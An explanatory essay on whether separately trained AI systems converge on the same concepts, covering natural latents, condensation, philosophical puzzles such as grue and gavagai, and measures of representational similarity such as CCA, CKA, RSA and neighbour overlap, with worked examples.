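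Suppose two such networks, with vectors of the same length, give every output the same probability for every input. Roeder and colleagues prove that their representations must then be related by f′(x) = A f(x), where A is a fixed invertible matrix. To see why, take any two outputs y1 and y2. The ratio of their probabilities is the same in both networks, so taking logarithms gives

(g(y1) − g(y2))·f(x) = (g′(y1) − g′(y2))·f′(x).

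Each pair of outputs gives one linear equation of this kind. If the vectors have M dimensions, M sufficiently varied pairs give enough equations to express f′(x) in terms of f(x). This requires at least M + 1 possible outputs. GPT-2 has more than enough, with a vocabulary of about 50,000 entries and vectors of roughly a thousand dimensions.

The result implies that if some weighted sum of the numbers in one network picks out pictures of dogs, then some weighted sum of the numbers in the other does too. But the matrix can stretch and mix dimensions, so two inputs that are close together in one network may be far apart in the other, and individual neurons need not match.

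This guarantee comes from the form of the network, whereas the natural latent theorem relies on structure in the data. The guarantee covers only the representation just before the output. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found that the final representations were closer to being linearly related than those from three earlier layers. The four models have vectors of different lengths and don't make identical predictions, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to them, but the result is consistent with it. In separately trained image networks, linear similarity rose with the amount of training data and the size of the network.

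Near-agreement, by contrast, guarantees very little. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that two networks can make arbitrarily similar predictions even when no linear map relates their representations. They measured the difference between predictions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

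Their construction is easiest to picture with four classes placed around a circle. In one network the order is cat, dog, truck, ship, so cats are opposite trucks. In the other it is cat, truck, dog, ship, so cats are opposite dogs. A linear map keeps opposite points opposite, so no linear map can turn one arrangement into the other. As the output vectors get longer, both networks become almost certain of the right class for every picture, and their predictions become nearly identical. But cats are still closer to dogs than to trucks in one network, while the reverse is true in the other.

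The exact theorem rules out very different representations because it uses the ratios between all the probabilities, including the tiny ones. For a picture of a cat, one network might give "dog" a probability of one in a million and another one in a billion. That difference barely affects the divergence between their predictions, so two classifiers can both fit their training data almost perfectly and still have very different representations. Nielsen and colleagues found a similar effect in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Some of the networks performed about equally well but had markedly different representations.

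They also defined a stricter distance between predictions, based on how the logarithms of the probabilities vary, and proved that networks close by this measure must have similar representations. On artificial data, wider networks tended to be closer by this measure and to have more similar representations. So large networks may well converge, but their accuracy doesn't guarantee it. Language models may be less prone to the problem than classifiers, because text usually leaves several next words plausible, and a model has to get the ratios between their probabilities right to predict well.

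### Condensation

A natural latent captures what all the observables have in common. But many concepts apply to only some observables, and data often have several layers of shared structure. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) allows a model to have many latents and records which observables each one helps to explain.

*Condensation* (Demski, 2025) compares such a model to the notebooks at an information desk. Each notebook is labeled with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor arrives with a set of questions, the clerk must fetch every notebook with a relevant label, and the pile should be as small as possible. Putting everything in one notebook would make every pile large, while giving each question a separate notebook would repeat the same material many times. The best arrangement puts material that several questions share in notebooks of its own.

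*Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives an example in which a fair coin decides whether three words will be about animals or tools. Each word is then one of two possibilities, such as "cat" or "dog" for animals. Storing each word separately takes 2 bits per word, so answering a question about two words requires reading 4 bits. But together the two words contain only 3 bits of information, because they share a topic. If the topic has its own entry, with one further bit for each word, then answering any question requires reading exactly as many bits as the answer contains. Eisenstat calls this perfect condensation.

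He proved that any two perfect condensations of the same observables must correspond. A latent in one model, together with all the broader latents above it, is a function of the matching set of latents in the other model, and vice versa. The broader latents are those that help explain the same observables and others too. Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A Summary of Condensation and its Relation to Natural Latents*, show that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of this theorem.

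The conditions are again demanding. For perfect condensation, every latent must be readable from any single observable that it helps to explain, as each word in Kirchner's example reveals the topic. Demski points out that some data don't allow even approximately perfect condensation. One example is a lamp with two switches that is on when exactly one switch is up. If the switches are set at random, no two of the three observables (the lamp and the two switches) share any information, so there is nothing to put in a shared notebook. Yet any two of them determine the third, so storing all three separately takes 3 bits when 2 are enough. Condensation also ignores how much computation it takes to get an answer from the notebooks, although limited computing power is one of Wentworth's main reasons for expecting agents to use abstractions.

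When condensation is only approximate, the correspondence between two models can weaken. In an informal description of the theorems in *Research Directions in Condensation* (2026), Eisenstat expects the two models to match one to one if the latents apply to clearly different sets of observables. Otherwise, he expects a small group of latents in one model to determine each latent in the other.

His example is a random walk, which moves one step up or down at random at each moment. One agent might summarise a long walk by recording its position at the midpoint, then at the middle of each half, and so on. Another might use slightly different cut points. Both summaries explain the walk equally well, but they share few recorded positions, perhaps none. Still, a few positions from one summary are enough to estimate any of the broader entries in the other fairly well. So two agents with the same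 data and the same predictions can have different concepts and still understand each other. This is a problem for the unique abstraction hypothesis, because neither set of cut points is better and the alternatives form a continuous range, where Wentworth expects discrete ones.

### Dividing up the observables

Natural latents and condensation both require the agents to agree on how to divide their data into observables. Even when the data and predictions are identical, a different division can give a different concept or none at all. Suppose the data consist of a fair bit S, a second copy of S, and two unrelated bits U and V. If one observable is (S, U) and the other is (S, V), then S is the natural latent. If one observable contains both copies of S and the other contains U and V, the observables are independent, and the only natural latent is a constant.

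Wentworth and Lorell usually picture the observables as parts of the world that are separated in space or time. That seems reasonable for a gas, where almost any large, well-separated parts give the same temperature. Other concepts depend more on the size of the parts. Nobody can recognise a dog from one of its atoms, so "dog" is not redundant across atoms, although it may be redundant across larger pieces of the animal. According to Demski, Eisenstat avoids the word "observable" for his starting variables because dividing observations into variables already imposes concepts on them.

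The choice of observables also matters in practice. Kirchner measured how well features from small language models condensed short pieces of text, treating each word position as a separate observable. On the openings of children's stories, the method found a feature for "once upon a time there was a", which carries information about every position at once. On random passages from web pages, no method did noticeably better than storing the words separately. Kirchner's explanation is that the concepts in web text don't line up with positions in a random passage, not that web text has no shared concepts. Phrases might be better observables. Kirchner had not yet tested the agreement theorem itself, which would mean checking whether separately trained systems with good scores find the same concepts.

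Agents' freedom to choose observables gives some support to another of Soares's doubts. He guessed that any definition of natural abstractions loose enough to include windows would allow "lots and lots" of them, and that a mind's architecture, training and objectives would determine which ones it noticed. His guess is close to Maxwell's useful abstraction hypothesis. The theorem is compatible with this view, because it guarantees translation only when two agents choose to explain the same parts of the world.

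Wentworth and Lorell suggest that agents who want to communicate look for parts of the world that have natural latents and use words to refer to those latents. Alice and Bob would still have to find out which of their words refer to natural latents, and over which parts of the world.

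## What could make a set of concepts natural if no single set is privileged?

Finding out what someone else's words refer to is harder than it seems. In Quine's best-known example, from *Word and Object* (1960), a linguist is learning an unknown language without an interpreter. A rabbit runs past, a native speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But wherever there is a rabbit, there is also an undetached part of a rabbit and a brief stage in a rabbit's life. Anyone who points at one points at all three, so "gavagai" might refer to any of them.

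The linguist could point at the ears and then at the tail and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. The answer should be yes if "gavagai" means "rabbit" and no if it means "rabbit part". But the linguist also has to translate the word for "same", and a colleague who prefers "rabbit part" can translate that word as "belongs to the same animal as". According to Williams's summary of the argument in *Gavagai again* (2008), such schemes hardly differ over which sentences are true. Quine concluded that words have a definite reference only relative to a chosen way of translating them, a view he called ontological relativity. In *Pursuit of Truth* (1992), he traces the problem to the fact that observation bears on whole sentences, such as "That's a rabbit", which all speakers accept or reject on the spot. This leaves open which objects the individual words refer to.

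This matters less for comparing learning systems, because a rabbit is present exactly when an undetached rabbit part is present, so anyone who knows about one knows about the other. The translation theorem for natural latents guarantees only this kind of equivalence, and by that standard the linguist and the colleague have the same concept. Rival concepts are a problem only when they carry different information but still fit all the data so far.

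### Grue and the ugly duckling

Nelson Goodman constructed the standard example of such a rival in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future date, say the start of 2030, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is both green and grue. These observations therefore support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the grue hypothesis implies that emeralds dug up in 2030 will be blue.

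Whether a concept looks simple depends on which words are taken as basic. Goodman used this point to answer the objection that grue should be rejected because its definition mentions a date. He defined a partner, bleen, by swapping green and blue in grue's definition. Someone who grew up with grue and bleen would have to define green as "grue if examined before 2030, and otherwise bleen", which mentions the date too.

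*Gruesome Counterfactuals* (Warren, 2021) reports that one of the most popular answers to the grue problem is that a green emerald would still have been green, but not grue, if nobody had examined it. This seems right, because examining an emerald doesn't affect its colour. But someone who thinks in terms of grue could insist that the unexamined stone would have stayed grue, and so would have been blue. The answer relies on knowing what an emerald's colour depends on, which a list of past emeralds doesn't establish.

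Goodman's puzzle also threatens the ordinary idea of similarity. Olson, in *Similarity, Properties and Concepts*, argues that anyone who explains similarity by shared properties has no good reply to a sceptic who prefers grue. In 1969 the physicist Satosi Watanabe made a related point precise with his "theorem of the ugly duckling", which shows that if every possible property counts equally, two swans share no more properties than a swan and a duckling do. This challenges the presumption that the two swans seem more alike because they share more properties.

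A category can include or leave out each of the four objects in the example of colour and shape, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible categories. Any two of the objects belong together in exactly four of these categories.

| Red ball and red cube | Red ball and blue cube |
|---|---|
| red | red ball or blue cube |
| red or a ball | blue or a ball |
| red or a cube | red or a cube |
| any of the four | any of the four |

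Each object belongs to eight categories. Any two objects share four of these, and each also belongs to four that the other doesn't, so every pair shares 4 of the 12 categories that contain at least one of them, or one third. With n objects the fraction is 2ⁿ⁻² / (3 × 2ⁿ⁻²), which is still one third.

Blumson's *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* shows that the obvious remedy, banning contrived categories such as "red or a cube", is hard to carry out by rule. Banning categories that apply to nothing makes no difference, since no two objects share them anyway. Allowing only the most specific categories, such as "red ball", leaves different objects with nothing in common. The philosopher David Armstrong banned "or" and "not" but allowed "and", provided some object has both properties. But "red" is logically equivalent to "red, or both red and a ball", so if "red" and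 "red and a ball" are both genuine properties, "red" is an "or" of the two, which the rule forbids. Blumson shows that Armstrong's rules leave each object with at most one property.

Blumson's own solution keeps all the categories but gives them different weights. Suppose red, blue, ball and cube have weight 1 and the rest have weight 0. The red ball and the red cube then share one of the three weighted categories that apply to either, while the red ball and the blue cube share none, as we would expect. But suppose we instead give weight 1 to red, blue, "matched" (red balls and blue cubes) and "mismatched" (red cubes and blue balls), and 0 to the rest. The red ball is then as similar to the blue cube as to the red cube, and shares no weighted category with the blue ball.

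"Matched" combines colour with shape, as grue combines colour with date. Someone who started with "matched" would have to define a ball as something either red and matched or blue and mismatched. *Epistemological Relativity* (Watanabe, 1986) proves a single theorem that covers both grue and the ugly duckling. Logic gives no reason to prefer one set of weights, so anyone who thinks some concepts are natural has to explain where the weights come from.

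### Where the weights might come from

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds*, a kind is natural if it corresponds to a grouping that does not depend on humans. David Lewis took the weights to be objective in this sense. In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), he argued that a small minority of properties are perfectly natural, such as the fundamental physical properties of mass and charge. Other properties are more natural the more simply they can be defined in terms of these. Green is therefore more natural than grue, because the definition of grue needs the extra clause about the date.

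This helps little with the English and Chinese language models. To rank the three Mandarin categories of rice (plant, raw grain and cooked food) against the single English one, Lewis would have to define them in the language of physics, and nobody can define cooked rice in terms of mass and charge. One set might be more natural, but we could never identify which. Blumson adds that everyday objects typically resemble each other in respects other than their fundamental physical properties.

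Richard Boyd's account suits everyday categories better. Birds tend to have feathers, beaks and wings, and to lay eggs. None of these properties is essential, since a plucked chicken is still a bird, but common ancestry and shared patterns of growth keep them together. For Boyd, a natural kind is a cluster of properties together with the causes that maintain it. Because of these causes, someone who has seen only an animal's beak can predict feathers. This is close to the idea of a natural latent, which also explains why several observables go together and can be inferred from each of them. Boyd's account excludes grue, because no cause links being green before 2030 to being blue afterwards.

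All the rice categories pass Boyd's test. The plant's traits go together because of its genes. Raw grain is hard and keeps for a long time because it is dry, while cooked grain is soft and soon spoils because it has absorbed water. But the single English category passes too, since the plant, the raw grain and the cooked grain have the same biological origin and much the same composition. Boyd accepted that which clusters matter depends partly on what a field is trying to explain. On this account, neither model is mistaken and neither has the privileged set of concepts.

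Rice is an easy case, because the Mandarin categories subdivide the English one. Whales are harder. Biologists group them with cows because of their ancestry, while someone interested in life at sea might group them with tuna. The everyday Mandarin word for a whale, *jīngyú*, ends in the word for fish, and English speakers used to call whales fish too. Classifying animals by ancestry and classifying them by habitat produce groups that cut across each other, so neither classification refines the other.

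John Dupré holds that both can be real. In *The Disorder of Things* (1993), he defends promiscuous realism, the view that there are many legitimate ways to sort living things, each based on real similarities that matter for some purpose. If the English model grouped whales with cows and the Chinese model grouped them with tuna, both could be right. (The word alone is poor evidence that the models would differ, since Chinese texts also explain that whales are mammals.) Dupré's view resembles Maxwell's useful abstraction hypothesis, except that Maxwell expects the number of good abstractions to be limited and Dupré sets no limit on the number of classifications. Dupré therefore needs a strict standard for "real similarity", since Watanabe's theorem implies that any two objects share properties. Boyd's causes could provide one.

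Goodman instead argued from history that green is a better concept than grue, because people have used "green", and other words for the same things, in many past predictions that turned out well. This history, which he called entrenchment, explains why English speakers say "green", but a community that had always said "grue" would have had equally good grounds for continuing. By this standard, each of the two language models has a set of concepts that is natural for it, because it learned them from its own text. Any agreement between the models would come from translation, contact and similarities in the lives of the people who wrote the texts. We would have no reason to expect a learner without access to human writing to form the same concepts as either model.

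Quine suggested a less arbitrary basis in a passage reproduced in *Evolution Quotes* (2012). He argues that people inherit a sense of similarity, and that natural selection presumably produced it because it fits nature's regularities well enough to support successful predictions. This explains why nobody is born with a concept like "matched". An animal that used it to predict which objects roll would expect blue cubes to roll. Selection can't explain the absence of grue in the same way, because until 2030 an animal that expects green emeralds and one that expects grue emeralds do equally well. Quine thought that a person's system of kinds changes and "even turns multiple" with age, and that scientific theory later provides more objective standards, so he didn't expect selection to produce a single permanent scheme.

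All these answers assume that two sets of concepts could be thoroughly different. In "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974), Donald Davidson argued that this makes no sense. An interpreter has to work out what speakers mean and what they believe at the same time, and can only begin by assuming that most of what they say about their surroundings is true. Anyone we can recognise as having beliefs must therefore agree with us about a great deal. If we couldn't translate any of a creature's noises, we would have no reason to think they were a language. He thought it also makes no sense to say that everyone shares one scheme, because that claim is meaningful only if schemes could differ.

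The part of Davidson's argument that matters for the English and Chinese models concerns smaller differences. If the Chinese model says that whales are fish, it might have a broader concept of fish, or it might have the usual concept and a false belief about whales. Davidson held that no evidence sharply separates these two descriptions. Researchers have an advantage over his interpreter because they can look inside a network. But his argument gives a reason to expect overlap only in what two systems say about the world, not in how they represent it. Wentworth's encrypted system, for example, behaves perfectly, so an interpreter could translate everything it says, yet its internal workings look like noise.

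### Subsets of one discrete set

In Wentworth's programme, the answer is that most learning systems pick their concepts from the same small, roughly discrete set. One system might track a gear's speed and another its temperature, but neither tracks the vibration of a particular atom. The English and Chinese models' concepts could then be different subsets of this natural set, with neither subset privileged.

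Being drawn from the same information isn't enough to make the concepts discrete. *Natural Abstractions* explains this with the gear. Let ω be its speed of rotation and T its temperature. A system could track ω and T separately, but it could also track just one combined quantity,

M = aω + bT,

for any numbers a and b. Varying a and b smoothly produces a continuous family of abstractions, each of which keeps slightly different information.

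With a = 1 and b = 0.1, for instance, a gear turning at 10 radians per second at 300 kelvin has M = 40, and so does a gear turning at 5 radians per second at 350 kelvin. A system that tracks only M can't distinguish the fast, cool gear from the slow, hot one. If it also tracks N = ω − 0.1T, it can recover both speed and temperature, since ω = (M + N)/2 and T = 5(M − N). Together, M and N contain the same information as speed and temperature, although no engineer would recognise either as a concept.

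The natural latent theorem gives no reason to prefer either pair. Any sizeable patch of the gear reveals both its speed and its temperature, and therefore every mix of the two. The natural latent is all of this information together, and the theorem doesn't specify how to divide it into separate concepts. *Natural Abstractions* made the same criticism of the theory as it stood in 2023. The mathematics defined only the whole abstraction, meaning all the redundant information at once, and no result showed that it splits into discrete parts.

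Whether concepts are discrete matters for the two language models because many human concepts seem more like mixes than like speed. The Mandarin word *xiào*, usually translated as "filial piety", covers obedience, gratitude and care towards one's parents. English speakers' idea of respect for one's parents may combine the same ingredients in other proportions. If the available concepts are discrete, a rough indication of one is enough to identify it, because no other concept lies nearby. If they form a continuum, the two models might have concepts that translate well into each other without being the same. It would also be hard to say what set of concepts both models had drawn from, beyond the shared ingredients.

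The later theory of condensation suggests one way to recover the familiar pair, because it tracks which observables each latent helps to explain. The motion of the next gear depends on ω, and the reading of a thermometer touching the first gear depends on T. A system that stored ω and T would need fewer lookups than one that stored M and N, which would have to look up both to predict either observable. This works because some things outside the gear respond to its speed and others to its temperature. It is less clear that things in a person's life respond so separately to obedience and gratitude. In Eisenstat's random walk example, each latent has its own set of observables, but the possible cut points still form a continuous range.

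Which concepts count as natural can also depend on the starting variables. *Natural Abstractions* describes two particles on a line that are either both to the right of zero or both to the left. If the variables are the two positions, either one shows which side the particles are on, so this information is redundant. If the variables are the centre of mass and the distance between the particles, only the centre of mass shows the side, so the information is no longer redundant. Physicists often use both descriptions. A defender of natural abstractions can reply that physical influences travel between neighbouring places, so variables that each describe one place are a better choice. This preference is reasonable, but it adds an assumption and is hard to apply to a model trained on sentences.

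*Natural Abstractions* describes concepts as only approximately discrete. Systems with different values or environments may do best with slightly different versions of a concept, but the paper claims that these differences are too small for distinct concepts to blend into one another.

In *One problem with natural abstractions is there's too many of them*, Charlie Steiner considers the plan of getting an AI to pursue human values by locating that concept inside it. He worries that there may be a great many natural concepts of human values, whereas the usual worry is that there may be none. People describe one another in several vocabularies, and more than one of these contains something called "human values". If one of these concepts is natural, he sees no reason why nearly all of them shouldn't be, and they may form a continuum. The more near-identical candidates there are, the more carefully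 people have to specify which one they mean.

*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* proposes that naturalness comes in degrees. A concept is more natural the more strongly efficient learning algorithms favour it, and the simpler it is to locate in efficient representations of the world. AI systems should then learn the most natural version in each cluster of similar concepts. This picks out one concept even from a continuum, if the ranking has a single peak. But if naturalness varies smoothly, it is almost flat around the peak. A concept whose ingredients are off by 1 per cent would typically score only about one part in ten thousand lower, so learning would exert almost no pressure to correct it. Different systems could easily learn slightly different versions. The ranking also depends on which learning algorithms one counts, which brings back the question of who the observers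 are.

### Four criteria that don't need a privileged set

Even if no single set of concepts is correct, some concepts can be better than others. The answers above and the theory of natural latents suggest four criteria for comparing them.

| Criterion | What it allows | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Translatability: anyone with one set can work out the other with reasonable effort | rabbits and rabbit parts; speed and temperature, or M and N; green and grue, for anyone who knows the dates | M alone as a substitute for speed; encrypted concepts |
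| Low cost: the concepts give correct predictions with little memory and computation | different sets that cost the same, such as the cut points of a random walk | a table of every detail; grue, for a learner that has to keep track of dates |
| Stability under new data: the concepts still work when the learner sees new kinds of case | rice as one category or as three | Alice's merged concept of colour and shape; grue, but only from 2030 |
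| Discreteness: there are gaps between the available concepts | any number of concepts, provided none blend into each other | continuous families, such as the weighted mixes of speed and temperature |

Translatability is the most permissive standard. It allows grue, because someone who knows an emerald's colour and when it was first examined can work out whether it is grue. This makes it a good test of whether people could understand an AI's concepts, but a poor test of whether those concepts reflect the structure of the world. A set of concepts can also be translatable only relative to another set.

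Requiring that concepts take few resources to use does more to exclude contrived ones, and Wentworth's argument that efficient and correct reasoning must use natural abstractions depends on this criterion. It also offers a reply to Goodman that doesn't depend on vocabulary, because a sensor for grue needs a clock and a sensor for green doesn't. But the resources a concept requires vary between learners. A language model that processes dated text might need only slightly more computation for grue than for green.

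Alice's concept fails the criterion of stability. The first red cube shows that she had merged two things, whereas an English speaker who learns the Mandarin words for rice only has to subdivide a category and can keep the old one. But nobody can apply this criterion in advance. Grue has fit every observation so far, and a concept that works for all English text may fail on a Chinese novel.

Discreteness differs from the others because it applies to the whole range of available concepts, not to any one of them. A million contrived concepts would be discrete if there were gaps between them, so discreteness can't make a concept natural by itself. But without it, there would always be a third concept between any two, and the claim that two systems draw on the same set of concepts would mean much less.

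Of the four, discreteness also has the least evidence behind it, but it should be testable. Researchers could train a series of language models on mixtures of English and Chinese, from all English to all Chinese, and track how each model represents respect for one's parents. As with goals that differ by small steps, an abrupt change would favour discreteness and a gradual one would suggest a continuum. Before reading a gradual change that way, researchers would have to rule out that the models had learned two distinct concepts and were blending them in changing proportions.

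## How is similarity between two systems' representations measured?

Researchers tracking how a series of models represents respect for one's parents need a way to compare vectors from different networks. They can't just subtract one vector from another, because one network may use 768 numbers for each input and another 4,096. Even when the widths match, the fifth number in one network need not correspond to the fifth in the other, because training starts from random weights and nothing determines which neuron will respond to what. The neurons may not match one to one in any order, because one network might store a gear's speed and temperature in separate neurons while another stores a different mixture of the two in each neuron.

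Researchers compare how two networks arrange the same inputs. They give both networks n inputs and record the neurons' activations in two tables, X and Y, one for each network, with one row per input and one column per neuron. They subtract each column's average from its entries. For an English and a Chinese model, the inputs could be sentences and their translations, which assumes that the two versions mean the same thing.

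Every measure ignores some differences between X and Y, and the choice of which ones to ignore largely determines the result. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) begins with a reason to ignore any difference that amounts to multiplication by an invertible matrix. The next layer typically computes σ(XW + β), where W and β are learned weights and σ is a fixed function. If we replace X with XA, where A is any invertible matrix, and W with A⁻¹W, the output stays the same. Roeder and colleagues' theorem also supports ignoring these differences, since identical predictions determine a representation only up to such a matrix.

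### Canonical correlation

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) ignores all invertible linear maps. It looks for a weighted sum of the first network's neurons and a weighted sum of the second's that rise and fall together as closely as possible over the inputs:

ρ₁ = max corr(Xw, Yv), over all weights w and v.

CCA then finds a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first pair, and repeats this until the narrower network has no directions left. The usual score is the average of the correlations ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on. In the gear example, the score is 1 when one network stores speed and temperature and the other stores the mixtures M and N, because each network's two values are linear functions of the other's.

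Kornblith and colleagues prove that a measure that ignores every invertible linear map, as CCA does, cannot distinguish between representations once the networks are as wide as the number of inputs. This is because n vectors in n or more dimensions are usually linearly independent, so a linear map can move them to any other positions. If researchers test two networks of width 4,096 on 1,024 sentences, CCA will typically give a perfect score even if the networks have nothing in common. A variant called SVCCA reduces the problem by first discarding the directions in which the vectors vary least.

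CCA also treats all directions alike, however much the vectors vary along them. Two networks that match only in the directions of greatest variation therefore get the same score as two that match only in those of least variation. Kornblith and colleagues think this discards real information, because networks that start from different random weights tend to share their directions of greatest variation, and because gradient descent, the standard training method, learns fastest along them. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, add that batch normalisation, a common step in training, applies an invertible linear map and changes how a network behaves. They therefore doubt that a measure should ignore such maps.

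Linear regression can show that one network has only some of another's concepts, but CCA can't because, like most measures, it is symmetric. The regression score is the share of the variance in one network's representation, X, that the best linear prediction from the other's, Y, explains. Suppose Y contains speed and temperature, uncorrelated and equally variable, while X contains only speed. Then Y explains all of X, but X explains only half of Y. CCA would give this pair a score of 1. Maxwell's useful abstraction hypothesis predicts partial overlaps of this kind.

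### Procrustes, RSA and CKA

Three other measures ignore rotations but are sensitive to stretching. Orthogonal Procrustes rotates or reflects one set of vectors to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining gap:

d = min ‖X − YQ‖, over all rotations and reflections Q,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Researchers usually scale both tables to the same overall size first, and can add columns of zeros if the widths differ. A similarity score is then 1 − d/‖Y‖, which is 1 for a perfect fit and can be negative for a very poor one.

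Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the distances between inputs in each network, so the networks' axes don't need to be matched. It lists the distances between all pairs of inputs for each network, and the score is the correlation between the two lists. The method comes from neuroscience, where researchers have used it to compare brain areas, people and species. With a rank correlation, the score depends only on the order of the distances, and it is 1 if the order is the same in both networks. RSA's weakness is that nearly all pairs are far apart. Among 1,024 inputs there are 523,776 pairs, and at most 2 per cent of them join an input to one of its ten nearest neighbours. Two networks could therefore differ in which inputs are closest together and still get a high score.

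Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for comparing networks, uses dot products instead of distances. Each network gives an n-by-n table of the dot products between its vectors, and CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables when each is read as one long vector. An equivalent formula is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

Rotating a representation or scaling it uniformly does not change its centered kernel alignment (CKA) with another representation. Kornblith and colleagues tested CKA on networks with the same architecture but different random initial weights, where each layer should most resemble its counterpart. CKA identified the matching layers, but measures based on canonical correlation analysis failed to. Using CKA, the researchers also found that image networks trained on different datasets had similar early layers but not similar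 later ones.

CKA can miss agreement between two networks. Suppose each stores speed and temperature, uncorrelated and equally variable, but the second has nine identical copies of its speed neuron. Both networks have the same information, yet their CKA is (9 + 1)/√(2 × 82) ≈ 0.78. If they stored a hundred such quantities and the second had a huge number of copies of one, CKA would fall towards 0.1. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves more generally that CKA need not be close to 1 even when two networks compute exactly the same function from the same essential features.

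Factors other than the training data may also lower CKA. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, trained pairs of simple linear networks to compress and reconstruct data. Without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, none of 48 pairs reached a CKA of 0.99 at any finite amount of training data, because the random starting weights determined how each network stretched its axes. With weight decay and enough data, the pairs agreed reliably. A low CKA between an English and a Chinese model might likewise reflect their training procedures.

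A similarity measure that ignores rotation cannot show whether two networks have the same individual concepts. For example, one network might store speed and temperature separately while another stores their sum and difference. If speed and temperature have equal variance, the second representation is the first rotated by 45 degrees (apart from scale), and all the measures described so far give the pair a score of 1. Resolving the dispute over whether concepts are discrete therefore requires a method that matches single features.

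### Neighbour overlap

Neighbour overlap compares only which inputs are close together. Let A(i) be the set of input i's k nearest neighbours in the first network and B(i) the corresponding set in the second. The score is the average of

|A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k

over all inputs. It ignores any change that leaves these sets intact, however much the distances change.

A small example shows how much neighbour overlap can differ from the other measures. Suppose two networks represent each of six pictures, three of cats and three of trucks, by a single number. The first puts the cats at 0, 2 and 4 and the trucks at 9, 11 and 13. The second reverses the order within each group, so the same cats are at 4, 2 and 0 and the same trucks at 13, 11 and 9. With k = 2, every cat's nearest neighbours in both networks are the other two cats, and every truck's are the other two trucks. Even the cat at 4 is 2 and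 4 away from the other cats and 5 away from the nearest truck. Neighbour overlap is therefore 1.

But the first cat and the last truck are 13 apart in the first network and only 5 apart in the second. To calculate CKA, we subtract the average, 6.5, which gives

x = (−6.5, −4.5, −2.5, 2.5, 4.5, 6.5) and y = (−2.5, −4.5, −6.5, 6.5, 4.5, 2.5).

With one number per input, CKA is the square of the ordinary correlation, so it equals (105.5/137.5)² ≈ 0.59.

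A third network could use five numbers per picture and place all six pictures almost equally far apart, with tiny differences that keep the distances in the same order as in the first network. Neighbour overlap and RSA would then both be 1, but CKA would be close to 1/√5 ≈ 0.45, because the first network's vectors vary along one direction and the third's vary almost equally along five.

| Measure | First and second networks | First and third networks |
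|---|---|---|
| Neighbour overlap, k = 2 | 1 | 1 |
| RSA, rank correlation | 0.58 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes score | 0.32 | −0.05 |
| CCA | 0.77 | 1 |

CCA's perfect score for the third network is an artefact of the small number of inputs. Once we subtract the average, six points span at most five dimensions, so a network that uses all five would score perfectly against any other network.

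### Stitching

Stitching tests whether one network can work with another's representation. Researchers connect the early layers of network A to the later layers of network B through a small added layer, and train only that layer. They then compare the combined network's accuracy with B's normal accuracy. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lenc and Vedaldi used this method in 2015 and found that early layers of image networks were more interchangeable than later ones.

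Stitching ignores any difference that the connecting layer, S, can undo. If S is linear, that includes every invertible linear map, as with CCA. If S is a large network, it may learn to do B's task by itself, in which case success is little evidence about A. The result also depends on the task. If B only has to distinguish cats from trucks, stitching can succeed even though A and B represent the differences among cats in unrelated ways. Still, stitching comes closer than the other measures to testing whether translation between two systems is reasonably easy. For example, a linear S would fail on Wentworth's encrypted system, even though the encrypted data contains all the information.

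### Chance levels

A score of 0.4 has to be compared with the score that unrelated representations would get by chance. For neighbour overlap, the expected chance score is k/(n − 1), because each of an input's k neighbours in one network has that probability of being among its k neighbours in an unrelated network. With k = 10 and n = 1,024, this is 10/1,023 ≈ 0.0098. In the example with six pictures it is 2/5, so a score of 1 there is less remarkable than it looks.

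CKA's chance level can be much higher. Suppose X and Y both have d columns, and all their entries are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Each entry of YᵀX is a sum of n products of independent numbers, so its expected square is n. YᵀX has d² entries, so the numerator of CKA is about nd².

For the denominator, XᵀX has d diagonal entries, each a sum of n squares and therefore close to n. Together their squares contribute dn². It also has about d² other entries with an expected square of n, which contribute d²n. So ‖XᵀX‖² is about dn² + d²n = nd(n + d). The same holds for Y, and the product of the two square roots is again nd(n + d). Hence

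CKA ≈ nd² / (nd(n + d)) = d/(n + d).

For d = 768 and n = 1,024, this is about 0.43. For d = 4,096 it is 0.8, so wider networks score as more similar even when their representations are only noise.

A trained network's vectors vary more in some directions than in others, which affects the CKA expected by chance. Shi and colleagues give an exact formula for the average CKA over all random pairings of n inputs: √(P_X P_Y)/(n − 1), where P_X and P_Y are the effective numbers of directions along which each network's vectors vary. If two networks have width 768 but their vectors vary mainly along 20 directions each, the chance level is about 0.02 for 1,000 inputs. Chance levels can differ greatly between layers of the same network.

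The problem remains even when the networks are really related. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) consider representations that share part of their signal, so that CKA would settle at some value below 1 with unlimited inputs. They prove that with a fixed number of inputs, the measured CKA approaches 1 as the networks get wider. In a very wide network, random vectors are nearly perpendicular and about equally long, so every table of dot products looks much the same. The third network in the example has the same property.

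Murphy and colleagues correct CKA by leaving out each input's dot product with itself, the main source of the inflation, and adjusting for the rest. The corrected score averages zero over random pairings. RSA hardly needs correcting, since its score for unrelated representations stays near zero at any width.

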